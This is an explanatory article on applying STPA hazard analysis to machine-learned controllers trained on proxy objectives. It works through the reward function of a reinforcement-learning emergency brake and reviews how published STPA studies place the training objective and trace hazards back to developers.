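# STPA hazard analysis of machine-learning components trained on proxy objectives

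## What are STPA and a proxy objective?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use STPA widely. It treats accidents as failures of control, so analysts study commands and feedback instead of the broken parts they would study with an older method.

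STPA was developed mainly around controllers that follow written rules, such as autopilot software or a plant operator following procedures. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. Training needs a target that a computer can calculate, and this is usually a stand-in for what people want from the system, called a proxy objective. An automatic emergency brake, which slows a car when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted, is a simple example for explaining both ideas. Engineers have built such brakes both with written rules and by training.

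### Accidents without a broken part

Older methods of hazard analysis, such as fault tree analysis, divide a system into components, identify how each could fail, and combine the failure probabilities into one for the whole system. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in their STPA handbook that this works only if components fail at random and behave the same together as they do alone. Software does not fail at random. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software leads to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a system where that behaviour is unsafe.

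The handbook gives the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because of a soft touchdown and a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trip, so the software kept the thrust reversers locked, as it should for an aircraft in flight. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft accelerated off the runway into a highway embankment. No single component had failed, so Leveson and Thomas trace cases like this to the design of the whole system.

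Leveson set out the theory behind STPA in the 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. In this theory, safety depends on enforcing constraints on how a system behaves, and accidents happen when the enforcement is inadequate. Enforcement can be inadequate because a part fails, a rule is missing, a signal arrives late or two controllers work against each other. For the emergency brake, the constraint is that the car keeps a minimum distance from whatever is in front of it, and the analyst looks for everything that could let the car violate this constraint.

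### The four steps

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to an emergency brake with hand-written rules. The example here is a slightly simplified version of that analysis.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Gautham and colleagues list death or injury from a collision (L-1), damage to the vehicle or other property (L-2) and loss of reputation (L-3). A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions. Their main hazard, H-1, is that the car is too close to the most important object ahead, which may be another car or a pedestrian. Being too close does not always end in a collision. STPA separates hazards from losses because designers have some control over the car's distance from a pedestrian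 and almost none over what the pedestrian does next.

In step two the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the processes they control, their control actions and the feedback they receive. The driver is at the top, the emergency brake controller and a separate speed controller are in the middle, and the brake and throttle hardware is at the bottom. Commands run downward. For example, the brake controller can command braking at three strengths. Feedback runs upward, including the distance and closing speed from radar and camera. The brake controller also sends the speed controller a status signal, so that the throttle closes while the brakes are on. An arrow means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas warn that it does not guarantee that the message arrives or that the receiver acts on it.

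A controller in this diagram has two parts, a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's representation of the process it controls and its surroundings, for instance that a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. The control algorithm uses the controller's goals, its inputs and the process model to choose control actions. Here it compares the time to collision, two seconds, with the time the car needs to stop, and picks a braking strength. If the pedestrian is actually 12 metres away, the process model is wrong, and the car will brake too late even if the control algorithm is faultless. The car can also brake too late when the distance is right, because the control algorithm waits too long.

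Step three takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. An unsafe control action (UCA) is one that, given or withheld in a stated context, leads to a hazard. There are four ways for that to happen:

| Type | Example for the emergency brake |
|---|---|
| Not provided | No braking command while the car is about to hit a pedestrian |
| Provided | A braking command while the nearest object is at a safe distance |
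| Too early, too late or out of order | A braking command only after the gap has fallen below the minimum |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A braking command that ends while a collision is still imminent |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete for the ways a single command can go wrong, and they treat braking that is too weak or too strong as a variety of "provided". In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat applied STPA to driverless haulers in a quarry. They object that going through commands one at a time misses accidents that only a combination of commands can cause.

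A written UCA has a fixed form. For the brake, one would read:

> UCA-1: The emergency brake controller does not provide the braking command while the car is on course to hit a pedestrian. [H-1]

The UCA has five parts. The source is the emergency brake controller, the type is "does not provide", the control action is the braking command, the context is everything from "while" onward, and the bracket links the UCA to its hazard. Thomas (2020) counts four parts in *Introduction to STPA* and treats the link as an addition. Reversing the UCA gives a requirement: the controller must provide the braking command while the car is on course to hit a pedestrian.

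The context needs the most care. According to the handbook, it should describe the true state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. Gautham and colleagues depart from this in their first UCA, where the brake controller gives no command although an object is approaching and the controller "detects an imminent collision". That wording excludes a pedestrian whom the sensors miss, though the danger is the same. If the context describes the true state, the analyst can identify the missed detection as a cause in step four.

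Step four is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a UCA occurs or why a safe command has no effect. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons a controller behaves unsafely: a physical failure, an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, or a wrong process model. In one of Gautham and colleagues' scenarios, traffic on the car's data network delays the distance readings, so the brake controller works from an out-of-date process model and brakes too late.

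In another of their scenarios, the braking command is correct and the brakes come on, but the speed controller keeps the throttle open. The cause could be a status signal that arrives late or that the brake controller never updates. The speed controller could also lack a rule to release the throttle, in which case every part is working as built. Gautham and colleagues simulated the version with the missing update, and the gap shrank to 1.9 metres, below the required 2.4. The simulation confirms that the scenario leads to the hazard, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen on the road.

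### Training a brake on a score

A learned brake controller has no hand-written rule for when to brake. It can be trained by reinforcement learning, which *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes as a loop. A program, called the agent, takes an action in an environment, usually a simulation, which returns a new state and a number called the reward. Over many trials, the agent adjusts its policy, the mapping from states to actions, to collect as much total reward as it can. A developer writes the formula for the reward, called the reward function, which can appear in several places in an STPA model.

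Other controllers learn from labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "pedestrian" for an image or "brake" for a recorded second of driving. Training adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. A label can also be a proxy, since "brake" may record only what one driver did, which is not always what the driver should have done.

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an emergency brake by reinforcement learning and published the whole reward function. In their simulation a car approaches a pedestrian at between 10 and 60 km/h, and the pedestrian either crosses the road or stays put. Every tenth of a second the agent chooses between no braking and three strengths of braking. Its reward at each step is

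$$r_t = -(\alpha d_t^2 + \beta)\,\Delta v_t \;-\; (\eta v_t^2 + \lambda)\,c_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, $\Delta v_t$ is the speed the car loses in that step, $v_t$ is its speed, and $c_t$ is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The weights are α = 0.001, β = 0.1, η = 0.01 and λ = 100. Both terms are penalties, so the best possible total is zero.

The left-hand term penalizes braking, much more heavily when the pedestrian is far away, because an agent trained only to avoid collisions could stop for everyone on the pavement. The right-hand term penalizes collisions, and part of that penalty grows with the square of the speed. Chae and colleagues explain that without this part, the agent would have no reason to slow down before a crash it could not avoid.

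This sum is a proxy for what Chae and colleagues wanted from the car. Their first aim was that collision should be avoided "no matter what happens". They needed a formula because training requires a number at every step of thousands of trials, and a simulator holds positions and speeds, not injuries. Waiting for real injuries would be unacceptable. Even simulated crashes were so rare that learning was unstable until the team stored them separately and used some of them in every update.

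So the developers look for something they can compute. In this formula, a "collision" means the car has crossed a line three metres from a pedestrian who is crossing the road. *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019) similarly defines an accident as the car being inside a "safe box" around the crossing point while the pedestrian crosses. Both definitions are sensible and arguably cautious, since a car can cross the line or enter the box without touching anyone.

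Other proxy objectives leave out more of what the designers wanted. *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) lists three aims for a learned brake: avoid collisions above all else, brake and accelerate smoothly, and do not stop too early. Its reward function penalises collisions and early stops, and gives a fixed bonus at every other step. The size of the control action appears only in the collision penalty. The second aim is therefore almost absent from the formula, and a jerky drive that ends safely gets the same bonus per step as a smooth one.

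### How a good score can go with a loss

The brake of Chae and colleagues does very well by its own measure. They ran 10,000 simulated trials at each of a range of warning times, and the brake had no collisions when the pedestrian stepped out with at least 1.5 seconds of warning. With less warning it had some collisions, which, according to the team's analysis, full braking could not have prevented. There are still three obvious gaps between this score and the losses on an STPA list.

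The proxy objective omits traffic behind the car. The agent receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position, and the reward depends on little else. A sudden stop that saves the pedestrian but causes a rear-end collision would therefore score as well as the same stop with no car behind.

Another lies in the weights. Suppose a crash has become unavoidable and the car is moving at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The penalty for hitting the pedestrian at that speed is 100.25 points. Slowing to 3 metres per second first reduces the collision penalty to 100.09, but braking adds at least 0.2, for a total of at least 100.29, so the harder impact scores better. A proxy objective is misspecified if it ranks some worse outcomes above better ones, and on these figures the formula does so by a few hundredths of a point. The figures leave out the discount that the training method applies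 to later rewards, which could change the result of such a close comparison. The fault also seems to have done no harm, since Chae and colleagues report that the car braked fully in the crashes it could not avoid.

In practice, the most important gap probably comes from the conditions in which the agent earned its score. The penalty for early braking favours stopping late. At 60 km/h, the simulation places the pedestrian 83 metres away. An emergency stop begun at that distance loses about 93 points, while one begun at 20 metres loses about 4. In the example run that Chae and colleagues plot, the car starts braking about 20 metres away and stops about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. Their training setup varied speeds and timings but not the road surface. If a slippery road halved the deceleration, the same commands would need 30 metres to stop the car. Gautham and colleagues note more generally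 that braking that is safe on a dry road can come too late on snow. An STPA analyst would record this as a UCA of the "too late" type.

An STPA team asks stakeholders what they cannot accept and keeps the answers as separate losses, which it may rank but need not add up. A developer writing a reward function starts from quantities the simulator can supply and has to put them all on one scale. The reward formula for the emergency brake covers only some of the STPA losses. It has a term for injury to the pedestrian in front, but none for injury to anyone in a car behind and no separate terms for property damage or loss of reputation. It also has a term for a needless stop. Under Thomas's list of losses for cars, a needless stop would be a loss of the transport mission, which most people would rank well below loss of life. Yet the formula deducts about 93 points for the earliest possible stop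 and about 103 for running into the pedestrian at full speed.

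## Where does a learned controller's objective fit in an STPA model?

STPA has no settled place for a learned controller's objective. The theory behind the method requires every controller to have a goal, but the standard diagram of a controller has no part for one, and published analyses put the objective in different places. The choice affects which causes the analyst is likely to consider and who has to fix the fault.

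### The goal condition

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson uses four conditions from control theory for controlling a process. The controller must have one or more goals, such as holding a room at a set temperature (the goal condition). It must be able to affect the state of the process (the action condition) and find out what that state is (the observability condition). It must also be or contain a model of the process (the model condition).

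A learned brake can meet the action, observability and model conditions and still be unsafe because of its goal. For example, the reward formula of Chae and colleagues gives a slightly higher reward at 5 metres per second for leaving the brakes off once a crash is unavoidable. Their trained brake did not do this, but the case is a good test of how STPA handles a faulty goal alone, because the error could occur even if the sensors, brakes and process model were perfect. An analyst would record it under UCA-1, the missing braking command.

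Leveson matches the action, observability and model conditions to the control actions, feedback and process model in the control structure, but defines the goal condition as the safety constraints that the controller must enforce. Leveson and Thomas have analysts record these constraints as the controller's responsibilities. In their aircraft example, the brake control unit is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid and for engaging them automatically on landing.

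STPA gives the analyst a place to record a controller's responsibility, meaning what it ought to pursue, but no place for the reward function that training pushed it toward maximizing. An objective is misspecified when the reward function doesn't match the responsibility.

Even for simple devices, STPA sources place the controller's goal in different parts of the model. Leveson's drawing of a standard control loop puts "set points" inside the controller, beside the control algorithms. Later in the same book, a thermostat's setpoint is part of its process model, along with the current temperature. The generic loop in the handbook shows only a control algorithm and a process model, while an appendix treats the thermostat's goal as separate from both. This hardly matters for a thermostat, since anyone can read and change the setpoint on its dial, but a learned braking controller has no equivalent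 setting to read or change.

### The handbook's list of causes

Suppose an analyst has written UCA-1 and is checking it against Leveson and Thomas's four general causes of unsafe controller behaviour. The hardware has not failed, and no other controller has sent an unsafe command. Leveson and Thomas attribute an inadequate process model to feedback that is incorrect, misread or ignored by the controller, late, never received, or missing from the design. None of these applies, because the brake's values for the pedestrian's position and the car's speed are correct.

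The remaining possibility is an inadequate control algorithm, which Leveson and Thomas divide into a flawed implementation of the specified algorithm, a flaw in the specified algorithm, and an algorithm that becomes inadequate as things change. "Specified" is an awkward word for a learned controller, because Chae and colleagues specified only a reward formula and a training procedure, and the training produced the rule for when to brake.

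An analyst could treat the reward formula as the specification. A bad formula would then be a flawed specification, and a policy that scores badly on a good formula would be a flawed implementation. This translation works, but the analyst has to make it.

### Four places to put the objective

There are at least four ways to fit the objective into the model. Each gives a different account of the same braking error:

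| Where the objective goes | What the analyst writes | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | Loss scenario: the controller has the right distance and speed but leaves the brakes off, because its rule for choosing commands weighs the cost of braking above the harm of a faster impact. | The team that trains the brake, or an engineer who adds a fixed rule on top of it |
| Process model | Loss scenario: the controller leaves the brakes off because it represents the faster impact as the better outcome. | Whoever maintains the stored goal, if the controller stores one |
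| Input from a higher controller | Loss scenario: the controller leaves the brakes off because a higher controller sent it too low a weight for impact speed. | Whoever can send a new weight |
| Developer's control action in training | UCA: the developer provides a reward function that scores a faster impact above braking, while training an emergency brake. [H-1] | The developer, or a reviewer who can stop the training run |

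The **control algorithm** is the most obvious place for the objective. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) comes close to putting it there in its analysis of a hospital warning system, where one loss scenario is attributed to "poorly designed control algorithms" that prioritize aggregate accuracy over clinical trade-offs. However, the algorithm in that scenario is a tuning routine that data scientists use while building the model, so the fault already lies partly in development.

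The weakness of this placement is that it encourages local repairs. For example, an engineer could add a rule that forces full braking in any unavoidable crash. The rule would remove UCA-1 in this case, but the formula and any other errors it causes would remain.

**Process model.** PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline by Rismani and colleagues for applying STPA to AI, takes the process model to cover all four control conditions, including the controller's "objective and constraints". Leveson's thermostat is a precedent. So is a footnote by Leveson and Thomas on tuning PID controllers, which set their output from the size, build-up and rate of change of an error. Leveson and Thomas treat the three tuning numbers as beliefs about how the process behaves, so bad tuning counts as a wrong process model.

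The analogy with tuning is only partly convincing. A tuning number can be based on a false assumption about the world, such as that a valve responds faster than it does. The weight that Chae and colleagues put on impact speed expresses how much a faster crash matters, which no sensor reading could correct. An analyst who files the objective under the process model will go on to the handbook's questions about feedback, none of which help with an error in this weight.

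Placing the objective in the process model works better where the goal is stored explicitly. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) studies systems that change their own behaviour while running. In such a system, a managed part does the work and a managing part reconfigures it. The managing part monitors, analyses, plans and executes, and these four functions share a store of knowledge. Diemert and Weber treat this store as a shared process model. It holds models of the managed part and the environment, working models for tasks such as prediction, and a model of the goals.

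Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types by their effect on safety. Type 0 adaptations do not affect safety-critical functions. In Type I, the system picks from a list of settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions. In Type II, it picks from a list of settings whose safety depends on conditions. Type III covers settings that engineers could not list in advance or could not show to be safe. For Type III only, Diemert and Weber ask analysts to consider whether the system's goals are out of date or in conflict. They do not explain the restriction, but presumably a bad goal can do less damage when the system can only choose among settings that someone has already checked.

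This question about goals led to one of the 33 loss scenarios in the analysis of Delta IoT, a wireless sensor network that reports incidents to security staff. In that scenario, interference degrades the network and the planner looks for a new configuration. The stored goals conflict, so no configuration satisfies them all and the planner outputs nothing. Some sensors stay cut off, an incident occurs, and the staff never hear about it.

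Still, that question would not reveal the braking error, which is a weight set too low in a single reward formula that is otherwise current and consistent. A trained brake controller that no longer learns is also not self-adaptive in Diemert and Weber's sense. Their model would better fit the training process, with the training program as the managing part and the reward function in the store of knowledge.

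A learned controller's objective can be modeled as input from a higher controller. In *Engineering a Safer World*, every controller is controlled by something higher, whose instructions may be missing or wrong. Leveson's example is the accidental shooting down of two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The fighter pilots were instructed to use an unjammed radio mode for a list of aircraft types that could not receive jammed broadcasts. The helicopters could not receive them either, but they were not on the list. A reward function with a missing term resembles that list. Diemert and Weber also allow for a higher controller that changes the managing system's goals.

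Placing the objective in the operating control loop suits controllers that receive their goal while running, such as a cruise control whose driver sets the speed. It fits poorly with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward changes the policy only during training. A trained braking controller turns distances and speeds into commands without calculating a reward, so sending a corrected reward weight to a car on the road would have no effect.

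For a fixed policy, the relevant input is a software update. Leveson and Thomas warn that an outside party may change an aircraft's control algorithm over the internet without involving the pilots or even the airline's maintenance staff. A retrained policy could be installed the same way, introducing the effects of a new objective that nobody receiving the update would see.

One option is to model the reward function as the **developer's control action**, a command that a person gives to the training process. Leveson's theory has always covered both development and operation, and it includes developers' mistaken models of how software must behave to be safe. Rismani and colleagues drew separate diagrams for data collection, model development and use. Qi and colleagues' DeepSTPA method extends STPA's control loops to the development process.

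The advantage is that the developer then gets the same scrutiny as any other controller. Why would a competent developer provide this formula? Chae and colleagues had included a term for impact speed with unavoidable crashes in mind, so the problem is the size of the weight. Slowing by a small amount Δv from speed v saves about 2ηvΔv in collision penalty and costs at least βΔv in braking penalty. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, braking therefore pays only if

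$$v > \frac{\beta}{2\eta} = \frac{0.1}{2 \times 0.01} = 5 \text{ metres per second}$$

Below about 18 km/h, the formula penalizes slowing further more than hitting the pedestrian. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 would lower that threshold to about 1.8 km/h.

An analyst can write a loss scenario in which the developer assumes that including a term for impact speed in the objective is enough, and the tests don't reveal the problem because they count collisions without recording impact speed. The developer can then give the term a larger weight and record impact speed in the tests.

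Neither repair guarantees how the brake will behave. As Rismani and colleagues point out, developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. In STPA terms, a corrected reward function is a safe control action that the process may not carry out as intended, so the analyst has to examine that possibility too. A new weight could also change when the brake engages in situations where its timing was fine before.

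The objective can be placed there only if the diagram includes the developer. The top controller in Gautham and colleagues' diagram is the driver, so an analyst using it would never reach a reward function in step three.

These placements can be combined. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how a typing error in the data that the flight computer used to steer caused the loss of a Titan/Centaur rocket and its Milstar satellite. Leveson treats the data as part of the software's process model, so the fault during flight was in that model. Its cause was in development, where the error survived because each group of testers thought another group was running the software with the real data.

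A wrong reward function fits the same pattern. If the policy has stopped learning, it is probably most useful to record the error as an inadequate control algorithm on the road and trace it to the developer's control action in training. Recording the inadequate algorithm connects the error to the hazard, and tracing it to training identifies someone who can correct the objective.

### When nobody can read the process model

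STPA analysts normally explain a bad command by asking what the controller took to be true. In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not come on during landing because the software has wrongly recorded that the plane has already stopped. This happens because the wheel-speed signal briefly reads zero as the anti-skid system releases and reapplies the brakes. An analyst can write that scenario because the designers gave the software a variable for whether the aircraft has stopped.

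A trained policy is usually a neural network, which turns sensor readings into commands through a large set of numbers adjusted in training. It may well track whether a pedestrian is close without having a variable for it, because the information can be spread over many of those numbers, and no designer has labelled it. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a conventional system, where engineers can check separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control one at a time. They add that analysing every combination of state and action at once quickly becomes intractable when the states are continuous.

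Senczyszyn and colleagues replaced the usual control structure with a breakdown of the mission into phases. To find loss scenarios by experiment rather than by reading the controller, they disturbed the trained policy in simulation, for instance with sensor noise, delays or wind, and looked for statistical links between the disturbances and unsafe behaviour. Qi and colleagues instead modelled the functions of a network layer by layer to look for root causes. Rismani and colleagues drew their boundaries around development and use rather than around the model, partly because the developers they worked with reported little insight into what their models had learned.

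None of these responses recovers a process model like the one in the aircraft example. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully interpret the policy's decisions and that they rely on correlations.

The objective is often easier to read than the process model, because the reward function is outside the controller and the process model is inside it. The reward function for Chae and colleagues' brake, for example, is a single line with four weights. An analyst who studies only the finished controller would overlook this more readable information.

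### Is "inadequate control algorithm" enough?

A defender of standard STPA could reply that none of this requires a new category. The handbook already lists a flawed specified algorithm as a cause, and a bad reward function can produce a flawed algorithm. STPA works backward from the hazard, so an analyst who keeps asking why the brake stayed off should eventually reach the reward function. Leveson and Thomas also warn that their model of causes is almost certainly incomplete and that analysts should not use it as a checklist.

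A stronger version of this reply draws on Leveson and Thomas, who name poor communication or verification of safety requirements as a cause of unsafe control. A team looking for this cause would compare the reward formula with the requirement derived from UCA-1, and could notice the low weight on impact speed.

STPA can class a flawed objective as a flaw in the control algorithm, but the STPA Handbook may not lead an analyst to look for one, because it gives less guidance on control algorithms than on process models. For process models, Leveson and Thomas suggest many things to examine, including current and past states, capabilities, predictions and the behaviour of other controllers. They also insist that analysts explain how a flaw arose rather than stop at "flawed process model". For control algorithms, they give three kinds of flaw and say that the specific reasons may depend on the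 application.

Their examples of bad algorithms are a processing delay, a crew procedure that omits an instruction to switch off a faulty unit, and software that assumes an earlier command worked. In each example, the controller has the right aim but pursues it badly. An appendix meant to help with loss scenarios lists four types of information that an automated controller uses, none of which is its goal: the state of the process, the state of other controllers, the automation's operating mode and the state of the human operator.

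PHASE improves on this only slightly. It includes the goal condition in the step where the analyst draws the control structure, but its instructions for loss scenarios cover only an incorrect algorithm or an incorrect process model. Diemert and Weber include a direct question about goals, but it is limited to Type III systems and to goals that are outdated or in conflict. They report that their list of questions made them reconsider points that might not have been obvious otherwise, but this is the impression of two people using their own method, and they leave a controlled comparison with standard STPA to future work. Their experience still suggests that an analysis depends on the questions analysts are told to ask as well as the categories in the method.

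Adding a question would fit the existing method. For security, Leveson and Thomas already have analysts ask whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw into the control algorithm. The equivalent question for a learned controller would be whether the unsafe action ever scores better in training than the safe one. For the emergency brake, one line of algebra shows that it does at any speed below about 18 km/h once a crash is unavoidable. For a controller trained on labels, the analyst would check whether the unsafe action is ever the labelled answer, as it would be if the recorded driver had braked too late.

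## What has STPA found in learned driving systems?

Published STPA studies of learned driving systems trace hazards mostly to data, sensors and testing. A few also list a bad training objective, usually in a single line that does not explain how the fault arose or how to prevent it. One likely reason is that most of the studies' control structure diagrams leave out the developers who choose the objective.

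### Who appears in the diagram

Qi and colleagues surveyed papers on STPA for systems with machine-learning components. They searched titles and abstracts for either STPA or STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, Leveson's theory underlying STPA), together with machine learning, robotics or autonomous systems, and found 144 papers. After they removed duplicates, passing mentions and papers that did not really combine STPA with learning, 31 remained, dating from 2015 to 2023. Eleven of these study road vehicles.

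Only two of the 31 papers model development as well as operation, and both deal with the safety and security of autonomous vehicles. The other 29 model only the system in use, with its operators, hardware and software. Their diagrams leave out the developer, so in step three the analyst cannot list the choice of a reward or a label as an unsafe control action.

An analyst could still consider the objective in step four, when asking why the controller behaves badly. The survey does not record how often anyone did, so the count shows where the analysts looked but doesn't prove that 29 teams missed a bad objective. Some of the teams studied systems that had no training objective. For example, one of the 31 papers is Gautham and colleagues' analysis of an emergency brake that follows hand-written rules.

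### DeepSTPA and the emergency brake

Qi and colleagues designed DeepSTPA to fill this gap and a second one. All 31 papers treat a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis, so a neural network appears as a single box. The DeepSTPA diagram therefore also covers development and the layers inside the network.

The development part has four stages. For reinforcement learning, the developer first prepares the environment by designing the reward function and the simulated scenarios. In the training stage, the developer chooses the network's structure, the balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, and the store of past experience that the network learns from. The last two stages are evaluation and deployment. Arrows lead back from the running car to the earlier stages, so an analyst who finds a fault on the road can trace it to a decision in development.

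As their example, Qi and colleagues took the learned emergency brake of Chae and colleagues. They list three mishaps to avoid: damage to the vehicle (M1), damage to its surroundings (M2) and human injury (M3). They then name five UCAs:

| DeepSTPA entry | Where it arises | What the published analysis adds |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1: incomplete reward function design | Developer, preparing the environment | A short explanation |
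| UCA-2: wrong hyperparameter setting | Developer, training the network | A mention as another human error |
| UCA-3: the brake component does not provide the correct action signal | The running car | A breakdown into UCA-4 and UCA-5 |
| UCA-4: kernel size or stride too large in a convolutional layer | Inside the network | A short explanation |
| UCA-5: a gap between the estimated and the actual best Q-value | The network's output | Four causes and four requirements |

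Qi and colleagues use their own numbering, so their UCA-1 is not the missing braking command labelled UCA-1 earlier. A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer fixes before training, such as how much each example changes the network. A convolutional layer scans an image through a small window. In UCA-4, that window is too large or moves in steps that are too long, so the layer loses detail.

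The reward entry treats the formula as the developer's control action. Qi and colleagues explain that a developer might neglect secondary goals, which could cause the trained brake to send wrong signals and lead to any of the three mishaps. They derive no requirement from the entry and state no context for it, although they count context among the four parts of a UCA.

Qi and colleagues work out only UCA-5 in full. A Q-value is the network's estimate of the total future reward for taking a given action now. The brake picks the action with the highest Q-value, so it can pick the wrong action if the estimates are wrong. They suggest four causes: the network performs poorly in new situations, it explores too little or too much, it needs too many examples, or it receives rewards too rarely.

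None of the four causes is an error in the reward function. A brake with perfect Q-values would follow the reward formula exactly, including any mistakes in it. Fixing UCA-5 without examining the reward entry could therefore make a brake with a badly specified reward behave worse.

Parts of Qi and colleagues' analysis also don't match Chae and colleagues' brake. UCA-4 concerns a convolutional layer, but the brake's network has none. Its input is 15 numbers (the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position at five recent moments), which pass through five fully connected layers. One of the requirements for UCA-5 is to let the network learn again from stored experience, but the brake already did that, with a memory of 10,000 past steps and a separate memory of 1,000 steps for rare events such as collisions. Qi and colleagues seem to have drawn more on general knowledge of deep reinforcement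 learning than on the details of this system.

The DeepSTPA paper concludes that DeepSTPA finds hazards comprehensively and that standard STPA finds them only partially. Its baseline was a published analysis of an emergency brake. The diagram in that analysis contained only sensors, a controller and actuators, so DeepSTPA's larger diagram was bound to yield more entries.

### What "incomplete" leaves out

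The word "incomplete" suggests that terms are missing, and the braking formula does lack some. Chae and colleagues write in their introduction that braking should be comfortable as well as safe, but nothing in the formula measures comfort. An analyst who compared the formula with the stated aims would probably notice the omission.

Other problems come from terms that are present. The braking penalty, for example, grows with the square of the distance to the pedestrian. Consider a car that brakes at a constant deceleration $a$ from speed $v_0$ and stops $e$ metres short of the pedestrian. Its total braking penalty is approximately

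$$\int_0^{v_0}\left[\alpha\left(e+\frac{v^2}{2a}\right)^2+\beta\right]dv$$

where $e + v^2/2a$ is the distance to the pedestrian when the car is moving at speed $v$. For a stop from 60 km/h that ends 5 metres short, the penalty is about 3.5 points at the brake's strongest setting, 5 at the middle one and 12 at the weakest. (These figures ignore the discount on later rewards, as do the others below.)

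The penalty for the gentlest stop is therefore more than three times the penalty for the hardest, although both leave the pedestrian equally far from the car. The gentle stop has to begin about 53 metres away, where the penalty for braking is high, while the hard one can begin at about 19 metres. The formula leaves out the car behind, and it also favours the kind of stop that gives that car's driver the least time to react.

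The weights also determine how much collision risk is worth taking for a better score. Waiting to brake hard scores about 9 points more than the gentle stop, and a collision subtracts a little over 100. Waiting therefore scores better on average if it adds less than about a 9% chance of a collision. This is hard to reconcile with Chae and colleagues' first aim, that the car should avoid collisions whatever happens. Any finite collision penalty creates some such trade-off, so it is more useful to ask whether the trade-off is acceptable.

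The formula underweights impact speed in slow crashes and gives it little weight in fast ones too. Its penalty for hitting the pedestrian is less than 3% higher at 60 km/h than at 10 km/h.

These conclusions are calculated from the reward formula, and a trained brake may not follow it closely. In the run that Chae and colleagues plot, the brake starts weakly and strengthens as the car gets closer, which is gentler than the stop that the formula penalises least. But they note that changing the reward weights would change how far from the pedestrian the car stops, which fits the idea that the weights shape behaviour.

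DeepSTPA could record a bad reward weight under UCA-2, since Chae and colleagues list the reward weights alongside the learning rate and the memory sizes. But a bad reward weight changes the target of training, rather than making training worse at reaching it as a bad learning rate does. An engineer who tuned the reward weights like any other hyperparameter, by choosing the settings with the best score, would be comparing scores on different scales.

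The problem is easier to see in a full UCA with a context:

> The developer provides a reward function that penalizes a gentle stop more than a hard one, while training a brake for roads where other cars follow closely. [M1, M2, M3]

In one plausible loss scenario, a competent developer adds the distance term to keep the car from braking for people who stay on the pavement, but doesn't check how it affects braking strength. The tests don't reveal the problem, because they involve one car and one pedestrian. Chae and colleagues tested their brake at speeds from 20 to 60 km/h in the pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. It had no collisions, but a brake that always stopped as hard as possible could also have passed.

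This scenario leads to two requirements that can be met without any insight into the network. The developer should compare how the formula scores a gentle stop and a hard stop before training begins, and the simulation should include a following car.

Newer learned brakes have more proxies to check. *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hafidi, De Giovanni et al., 2026) uses the same family of training methods for a brake that also reads physiological data from the driver. The brake adapts when it detects drowsiness, because drowsy drivers misjudge braking distances. An STPA of this brake would have to check both whether the reward function is sound and how well the physiological signal tracks the driver's judgement.

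### Fixing a reward with more reward

One of Qi and colleagues' four requirements for UCA-5 is reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide the agent during training. This addresses the problem that the agent has little to learn from if its only feedback is a penalty for collisions and collisions are rare.

An extra reward risks becoming another proxy objective. The distance term in the braking formula, for example, gives the agent feedback at every braking step and discourages needless early stops, as intended, but it also heavily penalizes a gentle stop.

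Some extra rewards avoid this problem. Suppose the developer gives every state a score and sets the extra reward at each step to the change in that score. Over a whole episode, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total bonus is the final score minus the starting one. If all episodes end on the same score, every policy gets the same total bonus from a given start, and the policies' ranking doesn't change. With discounted rewards, the developer must also discount the new score at each step. The distance term does not have this form, because its total depends on when and how hard the car brakes.

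Qi and colleagues' requirement does not specify which kind of shaping to use or how to check the result. Senczyszyn and colleagues also recommend reward shaping when their drone tests reveal a hazard, but they repeat the analysis on the retrained controller. In DeepSTPA terms, a shaping reward is a new control action by the developer and should get its own row in the UCA table.

### An end-to-end highway system

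*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends STPA in a similar way and applies it to a larger system, a highway autopilot that drives the car itself but may ask the driver to take over. The autopilot is end-to-end, meaning that developers train its modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning together. The analysis covers scenario design, data preparation, training, verification and deployment.

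Two of the 14 published UCAs are about what developers reward or score. In one, training overemphasizes efficient high-speed cruising at the expense of safety when merging from a ramp (UCA-LT4). In the other, the software that evaluates planned trajectories during verification scores emergency manoeuvres too highly (UCA-VF2).

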